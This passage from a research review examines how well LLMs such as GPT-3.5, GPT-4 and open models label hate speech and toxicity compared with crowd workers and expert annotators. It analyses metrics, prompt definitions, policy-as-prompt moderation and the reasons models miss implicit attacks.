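The 80% is a recall figure. The sample contained no harmless tweets, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%.

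Huang and colleagues then showed the 159 disputed tweets to new MTurk workers, three per tweet, and scored each "yes" as +1, each "no" as −1 and each "not sure" as 0. The average was −0.41, which would mean about 70% of the answers were "no" if nobody had been unsure. Huang and colleagues conclude that lay people tended to agree with ChatGPT.

This is weaker support for ChatGPT than it seems. The new workers saw only tweets that ChatGPT had not labeled hateful, and the researchers found these tweets debatable or extremely subtle. The workers might also have judged some of the other 636 tweets not hateful.

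The original labels came partly from crowd workers. For about two thirds of the implicit-hate tweets in the dataset, a crowd majority had chosen "implicit hate" before an assistant confirmed it. So the disagreement was largely between two groups of MTurk workers. The earlier group had a definition, examples and a qualifying test, while the published procedure mentions no definition for the later one. The later group's answers were also not a fixed standard, since they shifted when the researchers added an explanation to the tweet.

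Li, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *"HOT" ChatGPT*, compared gpt-3.5-turbo with the majority vote of five MTurk workers on 3,481 comments from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. The comments were mostly about political news and included harmless ones. The model and the workers received the same short definitions of "hateful", "offensive" and "toxic". The results below are for a prompt that asked for only a yes or no, and kappa is calculated from the published figures.

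| Concept | Crowd said yes | Accuracy | Accuracy of always saying no | Precision | Recall | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 404 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Offensive | 862 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Toxic | 801 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.86 | 0.44 |

Li and colleagues summarize this agreement as an accuracy of roughly 80%. But most of the comments were harmless, so always answering "no" would have been slightly more accurate for "hateful" and "toxic". Kappa is a better measure of the agreement, which was weakest on hate.

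The model and the crowd workers applied the same definitions differently. GPT-3.5-turbo missed two thirds of the comments that the crowd called hateful, but it overused the toxic label. When the prompt also asked for a reason, the model labelled nearly 1,600 comments toxic, about twice as many as the crowd did. It also labelled as toxic all but about 40 of the comments it found offensive, whereas the crowd found 240 comments offensive but not toxic.

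Li and colleagues asked the workers whether they "perceive" that a comment fits the definition. This question combines a rule with a request for a personal view, so it is hard to tell whether the model misapplied the definition or just differed from five people's opinions.

### ChatGPT and trained annotators

*ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) compared both ChatGPT's and MTurk workers' labels with those of trained annotators on 6,183 tweets and news articles. ChatGPT's zero-shot accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher than the MTurk workers' on average.

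However, the tasks included judging a text's relevance, stance, topic and framing, and none involved hate speech. A question like "Is this tweet relevant?" has clearer rules than "Is this tweet hateful?", and MTurk workers who hurry will do badly on either. *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Combat Online Hate* (2024) reports that ChatGPT reproduced human labels with an accuracy of only 0.609 across five datasets, on tasks that included hate speech, sentiment, stance and bot detection.

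Gilardi and colleagues also found that ChatGPT's labels were more consistent than those of either human group. But they compared repeated runs of one model with the judgements of different people, and a model can give the same wrong label every time.

For hate speech, Morbidoni and Sarra provide the most useful comparison with experts. They used Reddit posts that six trained annotators had judged for misogyny, first independently and then through group discussion. The annotators labeled 129 of the 1,303 test posts "misogynistic". The researchers asked gpt-3.5-turbo several versions of a yes-or-no question and took a majority vote. All scores except accuracy are for the misogynistic class.

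| Annotator | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| BERT, trained on over 5,000 labelled posts | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.89 |
| Single human annotator, on average | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.93 |

The model beat BERT, an older language model, even though BERT was trained on this dataset. But it was well behind the human annotators, who found more of the misogynistic posts and raised fewer false alarms. Most of this gap doesn't show up in accuracy, because calling every post harmless would also be right 90% of the time.

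Morbidoni and Sarra acknowledge that the human scores are not strictly comparable because each annotator judged only part of the test set (135 posts on average). The annotators also took part in the discussions that produced the final labels, which probably raised their scores.

The experts initially disagreed on about 48% of the posts they finally labelled misogynistic, compared with 6% of the rest. The model's accuracy fell to 0.53 on these disputed posts. It correctly identified 80% of those finally labelled misogynistic, but classified only 34% of the other disputed posts correctly.

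When the experts disagreed, gpt-3.5-turbo mostly answered "yes". The published rates imply that roughly four in ten of its false alarms were posts that at least one expert had also called misogynistic. Those errors are much easier to defend than flagging posts that every expert thought harmless.

GPT-3.5-turbo's F1 on this dataset was 0.53 against the experts' labels, compared with 0.39 against the crowd's "hateful" labels in the study by Li and colleagues. The positive class was about equally rare in both datasets (10% and 12% of posts). But misogyny is a narrower concept than hatefulness, and this dataset used a detailed scheme of categories, so the experts' labels may simply have been more consistent.

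Some evidence suggests that newer models can agree with senior experts more than junior annotators do. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) concerns evaluative language in TED talks, such as words that praise or criticise someone's conduct. When classifying the type of evaluation, the models agreed with senior researchers more than linguists in training did. They also nearly matched human performance in detecting whether a sentence was evaluative. But agreement was moderate at best for both models and people, and both struggled with the same categories.

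### When the gold label is wrong

Many of these apparent errors may be human errors. Kumar and colleagues tested this on r/worldnews, a large Reddit forum. They gave GPT-3.5 the forum's rules and compared its answers with the moderators' decisions. Two raters then examined 244 disagreements. They sided with the model on 48% of the comments it had flagged but the moderators had left up, and on 16% of the comments it had not flagged but the moderators had removed.

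A comment's survival is poor evidence that an expert judged it acceptable. In one of the comments left up, a user called someone an idiot, with an expletive, which clearly broke the forum's rule against personal attacks. The moderators may never have seen it. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier trial of a moderation tool called Crossmod, in which Reddit moderators said they would have removed 95% of the comments that they had left up but the tool had flagged.

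About a third of the 244 disagreements were false positives. The raters therefore sided with GPT-3.5 on roughly 65 of the 244 comments, or 27%. If the 244 disagreements were its only errors on the 1,000 comments sampled from the forum, correcting the gold labels would raise its accuracy from about 0.76 to 0.82.

On toxicity, the same team agreed with GPT-4 on 28% of its false positives, but their list of reasons for its false negatives includes no cases where the model was right. Counting 28% of all its false positives as correct would raise its accuracy by four or five points.

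Even these corrections probably favor the model too much. The raters examined only disagreements, so they could find mistakes in the human labels that lowered the model's score but none that raised it. When the model and the gold label were both wrong, the model's answer still counts as correct. The raters also knew which answer was the model's, since they sorted false positives and false negatives separately. Human error explains a real share of the disagreements, but not most of them.

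Newer results also suggest that the choice of human labels affects how often a model appears to flag harmless text. On the 900 newer texts that Becker and colleagues labelled by hand, GPT-5-mini flagged about 9% of the harmless ones, half its rate against the original HateBench labels. It still missed about 8% of the hateful ones. The texts were different too, so the labels may explain only part of the improvement.

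### Whose judgement do the labels match?

A majority label depends on who the annotators are. Röttger and colleagues cite findings that annotators who aren't Black are more likely to rate African American English as toxic, and that young adults and people who identify as LGBTQ+ are more likely to rate random comments as toxic. A different group of annotators could therefore produce different gold labels and a different score for the same model.

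Sachdeva and Boudol compared their nine current models with MTurk workers, so the models' thresholds for hate are low by the crowd's standard but not necessarily by experts'. The models had especially low thresholds for labelling a comment hate speech. They were generally stricter than expected when asked whether it dehumanised people, called for violence or supported genocide. They seem to apply the term "hate speech" broadly but interpret the more specific questions literally.

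The gap also depended on the group under attack, and not only for comments about Muslims. The models generally flagged comments about gay people only at a higher level of hostility than usual. For comments about Black people, the more capable models generally had higher thresholds and the less capable ones had lower thresholds. No single group of human annotators would match this pattern well.

One possible remedy is to have a model answer as a particular kind of person. Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2025) tried this with small open models, including Llama-3-8B, in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*. Their human data came from more than 8,000 MTurk workers, who supplied about 136,000 labels and details such as their age, race, religion and politics.

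For each group of annotators, they compared its labels with everyone else's on the same posts:

bias = (times the group was harsher − times it was milder) / (times they differed)

A bias of +1 means the group was always harsher when the two differed, and −1 means it was always milder. A group that was harsher 60 times and milder 40 times has a bias of 0.2. The models showed biases when they were given personas, but these differed significantly from the biases of the people they were imitating. A panel of simulated annotators is therefore a poor substitute for a diverse human one.

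In *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, Selvaganapathy and Nasim gave political personas to models with more and less safety training. The models with more safety training detected hate speech more accurately (69.0% against 64.1%), but the personas changed their answers less. This helps in applying one policy consistently but makes the models less useful for learning how people with different politics see a post.

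*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) also objects that model annotators tend to agree with each other more than people do, so replacing a human panel with models can make a contested question look settled.

Agreement can also be harder to reach outside English. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar, 2026) tested 17 models as zero-shot annotators of Bangla hate speech, a task on which people also struggle to agree. The models showed bias and substantial instability. Larger models weren't reliably better, and smaller ones more suited to the task were often more consistent.

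### Can unreliable labels still rank systems?

Researchers often need labels only to find the best of several hate speech classifiers. In *Can LLMs Evaluate What They Cannot Annotate?*, Piot, Otero and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model's labels are good enough for that. They used three small open models and three datasets in which three people had labelled each post. The human row gives the average kappa between one person and the consensus of the other two. The model rows give the kappa between each model and the majority of all three people.

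| Annotator | DETESTS (Spanish) | HateXplain | Measuring Hate Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 8B | 0.04 | 0.01 | −0.02 |

Two of the models barely beat chance, if at all. The prompt didn't define hate speech, and the models could answer only "True" or "False". The limit on answers may have especially hurt the DeepSeek model, which normally writes out its reasoning first. Piot and colleagues also tried a measure designed for subjective tasks, which compares the labelling patterns of two groups instead of checking answers against one gold label, but the models still diverged from the humans.

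Even so, the models' labels ranked classifiers in a similar order to the human labels. Some simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose the labels are wrong at a rate *e*, and their errors have nothing to do with a classifier's errors. A classifier whose true accuracy is *a* will then appear to have an accuracy of:

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e)

With 30% of the labels wrong, a classifier that is 90% accurate scores 66%, and one that is 80% accurate scores 62%. Both scores are far too low, but the better classifier still scores higher. As the label error rate *e* approaches 50%, the scores converge until the difference between them can't be distinguished from noise.

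The order can reverse if a classifier makes the same mistakes as the model that supplied the labels. For example, 300 of 1,000 posts might have wrong labels, and a classifier might misclassify 250 posts, including 200 of those 300. It would match the labels on 650 posts where both are right and 200 where both are wrong, so its apparent accuracy would be 85%. It would rank above the classifier whose true accuracy is 90%, although its own is only 75%. A classifier trained on the same model's labels could easily have this advantage.

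## Does putting the annotation guidelines in the prompt help?

For text-davinci-003, the benefit was small and unreliable. Adding label definitions to the prompt raised its macro F1 on one dataset, lowered it on another and made almost no difference on a third. Later models respond more strongly to written guidelines, but the guidelines often change how readily a model labels posts hateful more than they improve its ability to tell hateful posts from harmless ones.

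### Ten prompts for text-davinci-003

Roy and colleagues started from a plain prompt, which began "Classify the post delimited by three backticks as" and then listed the labels. Another version put definitions before this instruction, introduced by "Consider the following definitions." Two others asked the model to give either a reason or the group under attack along with the label ("also mention which group of people does it target"). Two more supplied either an explanation of the label or the name of the targeted group, which human annotators had already produced. The last four combined definitions with one of these additions. The table gives macro F1 for text-davinci-003.

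| Added to the plain prompt | HateXplain | Implicit hate | ToxicSpans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Definitions | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| Model gives a reason | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Model names the target | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Definitions + model gives a reason | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Definitions + model names the target | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| Human explanation supplied | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
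| Definitions + human explanation supplied | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| Target supplied | 0.57 | 0.68 (no explicit posts) | not tested |
| Definitions + target supplied | 0.53 | 0.67 (no explicit posts) | not tested |

In all eleven results for prompts that combined definitions with a request for a reason, the combination scored no higher than the better of the two alone. On implicit hate, each raised the score on its own, but together they lowered it to 0.32.

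The HateXplain definitions probably did little to correct text-davinci-003's existing overuse of the "offensive" label. They describe offensive text as using "abusive slurs or derogatory terms but may not be hate speech", which fits almost any post full of slurs. The same definitions raised gpt-3.5-turbo-0301's score from 0.39 to 0.49, but they also reversed its typical mistake, so that it tended to label hate speech as offensive.

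Adding definitions to the prompt raised text-davinci-003's F1 on implicit hate but did not make it more accurate. Accuracy went from 0.52 to 0.51, average precision stayed at 0.44, and average recall fell from 0.54 to 0.52. F1 penalises a large gap between precision and recall within a class, so the score probably rose because the model used the three labels more evenly.

Having the model name the target helped more on this dataset, raising accuracy to 0.61, but it lowered the scores on the other two. Many toxic comments insult one person or nobody in particular, so the question about groups may have been a distraction on ToxicSpans.

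### The gain from supplying the target

The study's main result is that including the target in the prompt improved scores by about 20 to 30% in relative terms. On HateXplain, text-davinci-003 went from 0.45 to 0.57, a gain of 12 points or 27%. The prompt included an instruction to classify the post "with respect to the victim community", followed by the group that annotators had recorded.

On the implicit hate dataset, the target entry revealed the correct label. The dataset lists targets only for implicit hate, so Roy and colleagues removed the 108 explicit posts and entered "none" as the target of every harmless one. A program could have labelled all 2,039 remaining posts correctly from this entry alone, because "none" always meant "not hate" and any other entry meant "implicit hate".

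Text-davinci-003 did not benefit from this. Its accuracy was only 0.73. In a like-for-like comparison without the explicit posts, supplying the target left its macro F1 at 0.68, the same as with the plain prompt. Flan-T5-large's score fell from 0.63 to 0.57. Gpt-3.5-turbo-0301's score rose from 0.52 to 0.61, but the leak could account for all of that gain.

HateXplain has at most a partial version of the same problem. Crowd workers recorded target communities for posts of all three classes (Mathew, Saha et al., 2021), and the dataset's Hugging Face page describes the entry as a list of communities "present in the post". A normal post can therefore have a group attached, and the bias tests that Mathew and colleagues propose rely on normal posts that mention one. However, they also describe the task as deciding which groups the hateful or offensive speech targets, so workers may have left the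 entry empty more often for normal posts. An empty entry would then be a clue to the label. Neither paper reports how often this happened.

Text-davinci-003's accuracy rose from 0.47 to 0.57 on 1,924 HateXplain posts. The standard error of such a difference is only about 1.6 points, so the gain is probably too large to be chance, though it could still come partly from the leak. Roy and colleagues describe their results as significant, but they report a p-value of 0.99 for this gain, which would normally mean there was no evidence of a difference. This may be because they used the Mann-Whitney U test, which compares two sets of ranked values. If they applied it to the labels themselves, it would detect a change in how often the model used each label, not in how often it was right.

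The human explanations had a similar flaw. In HateXplain, they are the words that annotators highlighted, on average between five and six per post. Normal posts have no highlights, so Roy and colleagues supplied the whole post instead, which made the length of the explanation a clue to the label. They did the same for non-toxic comments in ToxicSpans, but text-davinci-003's score there fell from 0.71 to 0.64, so the model may not have used this clue.

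Even without a leak, a researcher with unlabelled posts has no list of their targets, and somebody would have to read the posts to make one. The practical option is to have the model name the target, which helped text-davinci-003 on one of three datasets.

### A stricter or more lenient annotator

GPT-3.5 relied heavily on a definition of toxicity to identify toxic comments. Kumar and colleagues' main prompt included Google's definition, which describes a toxic comment as "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave a discussion. When they removed the definition and tested the model on 1,000 comments, half of them toxic, recall dropped from 0.84 to 0.13, while precision rose from 0.69 to 0.85.

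These figures imply that GPT-3.5 flagged about 420 toxic comments and 190 harmless ones when the prompt included the definition, but only about 65 and 11 when it didn't. Without the definition, GPT-3.5 seems to have interpreted "toxic" as something much worse than rude.

Morbidoni and Sarra found the opposite effect with misogyny. They gave gpt-3.5-turbo a short description of the types of misogynistic and harmless content in their dataset, similar to the guidance the expert annotators had received. Precision rose from 0.39 to 0.49 and recall fell from 0.70 to 0.53. The model wrongly flagged about 70 fewer posts but missed about 22 more of the 129 misogynistic ones. F1 barely changed, from 0.50 to 0.51, because the gain in precision offset the loss in recall.

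One definition made the model flag more posts and the other made it flag fewer. A measure from signal detection theory, called d′ ("d prime"), can show whether the model also got better at telling the two kinds of post apart:

d′ = z(recall) − z(false positive rate)

The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that the model flags, and z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. If a model's threshold for answering "yes" drops, both terms rise together and d′ stays roughly the same. For example, when Kumar and colleagues raised GPT-3.5's cutoff from 6 to 9 out of 10, recall fell from 0.81 to 0.34, but d′ works out at about 1.3 in both cases.

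A third comparison comes from *Improving Hate Speech Detection with Large Language Models*, by Umansky, Kubli and colleagues. They gave GPT-4o-mini the same German-language codebook as their human annotators, and also tried a version with a short United Nations definition of hate speech. The 494 test comments came from discussions under online articles, and both hate speech and toxic comments counted as positive. The figures below are calculated from the three studies' published results.

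| Model and task | Guidelines in the prompt | Recall | False positive rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, toxicity | none | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.9 |
| GPT-3.5, toxicity | definition | 0.84 | 0.38 | 1.3 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, misogyny | none | 0.70 | 0.12 | 1.7 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, misogyny | description of categories | 0.53 | 0.06 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, hate or toxicity | short UN definition | 0.76 | 0.24 | 1.4 |
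| GPT-4o-mini, hate or toxicity | annotators' codebook | 0.95 | 0.41 | 1.9 |

Adding the misogyny guidelines to the prompt changed gpt-3.5-turbo's threshold for labelling a post misogynistic, but did not make it better at telling misogynistic posts from others. Guidelines can change how a model ranks posts only if they contain information it would not otherwise use, and these probably contained little of that.

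The toxicity definition mostly moved the threshold too, but it also seems to have helped the model distinguish toxic comments from non-toxic ones. With the definition and a cutoff of 9, GPT-3.5 found 34% of toxic comments at a precision of 0.88, compared with 13% at 0.85 without the definition. However, if Kumar and colleagues used the same cutoff for both prompts, lowering it for the prompt without the definition might have caught many of the toxic comments that the model missed.

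The difference was largest for GPT-4o-mini. The UN definition concerns attacks on people's identity, and of the 58 comments that the model missed with this definition, 45 had gold labels of toxic but not hate speech. The model seems to have applied the definition it was given, which was narrower than the standard that Umansky and colleagues used to score it.

A third prompt in the same study had the model choose directly between hate speech, toxic speech and neither. The published two-class counts treat "toxic" answers as negative for this prompt but positive for the others, which gives it a recall of 0.39 and a precision of 0.83. Counting them as positive here too raises its recall to 0.97 and lowers its precision to 0.61.

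### Which parts of a definition matter

More detailed definitions do not help every model. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) collected 20 definitions of hate speech and identified 14 elements in them, such as a list of protected characteristics or a statement that hate can be implicit. It combined these elements into new definitions and tested the new definitions with three open models on three datasets.

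On two of the datasets, Llama-3-8B did best when the prompt contained no definition. On HateCheck, a set of sentences written to test hate speech detectors, its macro F1 dropped from 84.8 to 76.7 out of 100 when the prompt included HateCheck's own definition. Melis and colleagues suspect that the model had seen HateCheck in training, which would inflate its no-definition score. Flan-T5-XL improved with every definition. Mistral-7B generally needed the longer definitions to improve, and its HateCheck score rose from 78.6 with no definition to 81.7 at best.

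The effects of single elements on Mistral-7B are more informative. One definition included an exception for attacks on someone's personality, ideas or opinions. Compared with no definition, it reduced errors on harmless but misleading sentences from 35% to 23% but increased errors on hate with disguised spellings from 21% to 29%, so the model had largely become more lenient. A definition that instead mentioned coded language, irony and stereotypes made the model modestly better at telling hate from harmless text, reducing the two error rates to 28% and 20%.

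Guidelines also need to define what doesn't count as hate speech. According to *Leveraging the Potential of Prompt Engineering for Hate Speech Detection* (2025), defining only hate speech made almost no difference to Llama2-7B, which tended to label too many posts hateful. Defining both hate speech and non-hate speech raised F1 by 7% on average. Exceptions such as reclaimed slurs fit naturally in the definition of non-hate speech.

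Longer prompts also cost more. In Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues' *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways* (2024), adding definitions made the fixed part of the prompt 92% longer but improved gpt-3.5-turbo's overall accuracy on a set of tasks that included toxicity. Small changes in wording could also shift how often a model used each label.

### From definitions to whole policies

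Some platforms now put entire moderation policies in the prompt. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) compares this with the traditional method, in which people labelled thousands of posts according to a policy and engineers trained a classifier on the labels. A change of policy could make those labels obsolete. With policy-as-prompt, the team edits the prompt and the new rules apply to the next post.

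The drawback is that the prompt's wording alone has to convey the policy. A large labelled dataset can average out individual annotators' misunderstandings, but a badly phrased sentence in a prompt affects every decision. It can also be hard to tell whether a mistake came from the policy's wording or the model's interpretation of it.

Palla and colleagues at Spotify tested GPT-4o-mini on 2,115 requests for playlists that moderators had labelled under categories such as hate, self-harm and sexual content. They rewrote the policy in several styles. A version with bullet points and sections was the most accurate, and a wordy one was the least. Two other versions had almost identical accuracy (78.9% and 79.0%) but labelled some requests differently. Adding facts and examples to the policy improved accuracy on average, though some categories benefited much more than others.

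Kumar and colleagues' r/worldnews test was an early example of this approach. They ran the same test on 95 Reddit forums in all, and GPT-3.5 had a median precision of 83% but a median recall of only 40%. Accuracy was 82% for r/movies and 38% for r/askscience, where moderators often need scientific knowledge that isn't in the written rules. Adding Reddit's site-wide etiquette to the rules hardly changed the results on the three forums where they tried it.

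The model often lacked the context it needed. Adding the comment that a post replied to corrected 35% of GPT-3.5's errors in a later sample. But Kumar and colleagues reran only the comments the model had got wrong, so they could not tell whether the extra text would have made any correct decisions wrong.

Human codebooks also work unevenly with stronger models. Pangakis and Wolken (2024), in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, used GPT-4 to repeat 27 annotation tasks from published social science studies, with prompts based on the instructions given to the human annotators. The datasets were not openly available online, so GPT-4 was unlikely to have memorised the answers. Its median F1 was 0.71, but on nine tasks its precision or recall was below 0.5. Recall was higher than precision on 20 of the 27 tasks, which means GPT-4 usually applied the categories too broadly. Revising the prompts based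 on its mistakes helped only slightly.

Developers have since begun training models specifically to apply guidelines given in the prompt. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), the prompt contains an instruction, a policy and the content, and the model estimates the probability of a violation. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model, takes a policy written by the developer using it and returns a label with an explanation. Neumann and Turk (2026) argue in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that even as such models improve, rules in a prompt will never fully determine what a model does.

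### Do models follow the rules they are given?

A model can be accurate without using the guidelines. If a definition matches what the model already associates with "hate speech", the model will give the same answer whether it applies the definition or not. A researcher can test whether the model is using the definition by changing it and checking whether the answers change.

Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, tested whether models follow the definitions in a prompt by swapping them between labels. For example, the prompt might give the definition of a march under the label "rally". A model that follows the prompt should then label a march "rally". Mistral-7B did so for only 3% to 13% of texts, depending on the dataset, and kept the original label for 21% to 56%. Most of its other answers matched neither label. Training the model on labelled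 examples raised its ordinary scores but made it keep the original labels more often.

The texts concerned protests, political violence and party platforms, not hate speech, and Mistral-7B is a small model. The test is also harder than normal use, because a sensible codebook wouldn't define a rally as a march. An online platform is more likely to adjust a definition, for instance by adding age to the list of protected characteristics, and a model might handle that better.

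*On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) made more realistic changes. It tested nine models on toxicity datasets from social media, gaming, news sites and forums, and sometimes replaced a dataset's definition with that of a related concept. For example, the prompt might define hate speech when the task was to find any disruptive behaviour in a game. These replacements changed the models' labels but not their reported confidence, so a researcher can't rely on confidence scores to reveal that they pasted in the wrong definition.

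Most errors remained even when the models had the right guidelines. Definitions, examples and automatic prompt refinement corrected 34.8% of the errors the models made when given just the name of the task. Errors made with high confidence were especially hard to correct.

That figure has to be weighed against the correct labels that the same additions make wrong. On a yes-or-no question, replacing every answer with a coin flip would correct half of the errors but also make half of the correct labels wrong. If a model labels 80 of 100 posts correctly, fixing 34.8% of its 20 errors gains about seven correct labels, and making seven of the original 80 wrong would cancel the gain.

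Casanova and colleagues also found a way to predict which model will suit a task. They asked each model to explain in its own words what makes content toxic, and measured how similar the explanation was to the dataset's definition. Models with closer explanations tended to be more accurate on that dataset, with a correlation of 0.41 after accounting for differences between datasets. The method needs only a few prompts and no gold labels. The nine models date mostly from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may be easier to steer.

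A model and a human annotator may disagree because of flaws in the guidelines. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) lists three possible causes of disagreement: the model failed to apply a clear rule, the guidelines did not cover the case, or the gold label was ambiguous or inconsistent with the guidelines. Human annotators can settle unclear cases in training sessions, but a zero-shot model has only the written guidelines, which don't always include those decisions.

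Sometimes even the written guidelines are unavailable. Most of the political science studies used in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) had not published their codebooks, so the researchers built one for each study from its published article. GPT-5.5 drafted the rules, including when to answer yes or no and which cases are borderline. The researchers then checked every part against the article and corrected it where necessary.

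Some failures are easy to detect before anyone labels a post. *Codebook LLMs* (2024) proposes checking whether a model returns only permitted labels and whether it can name the right label when given a verbatim definition from the codebook. Another check is to reorder the categories, which should not change the labels but did for all four models in the study.

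## Why does it miss implicit attacks and their targets?

An implicit attack depends on something the reader has to supply, such as a stereotype or the hidden meaning of a word. Text-davinci-003 seems to have learned many of these stereotypes, because it could often explain what a hateful post implied. It was much less reliable at identifying on its own whether a post contained an attack and what kind.

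### What the reader has to supply

Ziems and colleagues give a mild example: "We shouldn't lower our standards just to hire more women." None of the words are rude, and taken literally the sentence only argues for keeping standards high. But it assumes that hiring more women would mean lowering standards, which implies that women, the target, are less qualified. "We shouldn't lower our standards just to hire faster" has the same structure but demeans nobody.

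ElSherief and colleagues examined 100 implicit hate tweets that their best classifier had labelled harmless. The classifier was a BERT model trained on labelled tweets from the same dataset, so its errors show what makes such posts hard to classify in general, but not what text-davinci-003 got wrong.

| What the reader has to work out | Example | Share of the missed tweets |
|---|---|---|
| How a person or group is framed | a Nazi soldier described as "super cool" | 25% |
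| An unstated link between two statements | "I like him and he's white" | 19% |
| An idiom or colloquial phrase | "infrastructure is the white man's game" | 17% |
| A coded symbol | #WPWW, short for "white pride world wide" | 15% |
| Irony | "hey kids, wanna replace white people" | 15% |
| Common sense about social relations | "POC need us and not the other way around" | 11% |
| A metaphor | a racially mixed society as a "mongrel future" | 7% |

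The shares add up to 109%, so some tweets must have posed more than one difficulty.

The classifier missed 36% of the tweets in the "incitement" category and 30% of those expressing white grievance, but only 9% of the ironic ones and 6% of the threats. Incitement here includes praise for a hate group or for white unity, so these tweets may not mention a victim. The figures for irony and threats probably understate how often the classifier misses such tweets. ElSherief and colleagues originally had 134 ironic and 57 threatening tweets. They added hundreds more, partly by searching for tweets that an earlier BERT classifier had put in those categories, and these are likely to be easy for another BERT model.

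Giving the classifier background facts did not help. ElSherief and colleagues matched words in the tweets to entries in the knowledge bases Wikidata and ConceptNet, but F1 for detecting implicit hate fell from 70.4 to 69.9 with Wikidata and 69.3 with ConceptNet. To recognize what someone is insinuating by sharing a headline about "three Muslims convicted", a model needs to infer why the writer mentioned the religion, and information about Islam doesn't reveal that.

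### Finding the target

For each implicit hate tweet, two annotators also wrote the target and the implied statement, such as "mexicans are incompetent". ElSherief and colleagues trained GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, to produce both from the tweet alone. Its wording matched the annotators' more closely for the target (a word-overlap score of 84 out of 100) than for the implied statement (75). One likely reason is that the target's name often appears in the tweet.

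A model that copies a group's name from the post will get the target wrong when the post names one group but attacks another. For the tweet "soon white people will not be a majority anywhere", GPT-2 gave the target as "whites". The human answer was "minorities", because the tweet implies that minorities want to take over. Posts expressing white grievance often present white people as victims and leave the reader to infer who is to blame.

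The human answers are not always consistent either. For "white revolution is the only solution", one annotator named "white people" as the target and wrote that the phrase implies they are superior to other races. GPT-2 answered "non-white people", which fits the usual meaning of "target" better but would score badly against that annotator's answer.

Roy and colleagues got better labels from text-davinci-003 on this dataset when they also asked it to name the target. They scored only the label, so the result does not show how often the model named the right group. Their prompt asked for the label before the target, and the model writes from left to right, so writing out the target could not have improved the label. Mentioning targeted groups in the instruction may have been enough to change how the model read the post.

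### Hate that three models missed

Roy and colleagues also classified the errors that text-davinci-003 shared with gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 and Flan-T5-large. In four of the error types, the models labelled hateful, offensive or toxic posts as normal or non-toxic.

| Type | Dataset | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit meaning | ToxicSpans | a sarcastic remark about how "white christian friends" would react to someone gay and black |
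| Unknown coinage | HateXplain | an invented insult for Muslims |
| Word with a second, slang sense | HateXplain | "dyke", which can mean an embankment or a lesbian |
| Negation | HateXplain | a joke that no Black person, referred to by a slur, "was harmed during the making of this film" |

To find these types, Roy and colleagues used the models' answers to a prompt that contained definitions and asked for a reason. They took the posts that all three models had mislabelled, ranked them by how closely the model's reason resembled the human explanation, and selected 80 with low similarity. A topic model, a program that groups texts by the words they tend to share, then sorted these posts into three topics per dataset. Two researchers named each topic from its most typical words, and three experts agreed on what the names meant.

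This method can suggest causes but can't show how common each one is. It leaves out errors that only text-davinci-003 made, and it favours posts that the models explained badly. The prompt was also one of the worst for this model on HateXplain, so some of the errors might not have occurred with the plain prompt.

The topic names are also questionable, because a topic model groups posts by vocabulary, not by why GPT-3 got them wrong. The words listed for the "negation" topic include "toxic", "masculinity" and "women", but no negations. In the film example, the main difficulty is probably recognising the reference rather than understanding the word "no". The joke copies the notice in film credits that no animals were harmed and puts Black people in the animals' place, so a reader who doesn't recognise the notice will miss the insult.

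Some of the misses may not be mistakes. For example, one text containing a word with a second sense is the caption of a Brassaï photograph taken in a lesbian bar in Paris. Its gold label was "offensive", but "normal" is a reasonable label for a description of a photograph.

Only the "implicit meaning" error type clearly concerns implicit attacks, since most of the HateXplain examples contain openly insulting words. All the error types that Roy and colleagues found in the implicit hate dataset were false alarms.

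### Indirect insults, sarcasm and opinion

Kumar and colleagues counted the reasons for such errors, although they studied GPT-4 and toxicity in general. Two raters read 100 toxic comments that GPT-4 had labelled non-toxic and agreed closely on the reasons (kappa = 0.85).

| Reason for the miss | Share |
|---|---|
| No explicit or direct attack on a person | 27% in the text of the paper, 45% in its table |
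| Sarcasm or humour | 23% |
| Presented as an opinion | 22% |
| Neutral | 7% |

The paper gives two figures for the first reason, 45% and 27%, and doesn't explain why. The shares add up to 97% with the first figure and 79% with the second. If each comment had one main reason, 45% is more plausible, but the raters may also have used rarer categories that the table leaves out.

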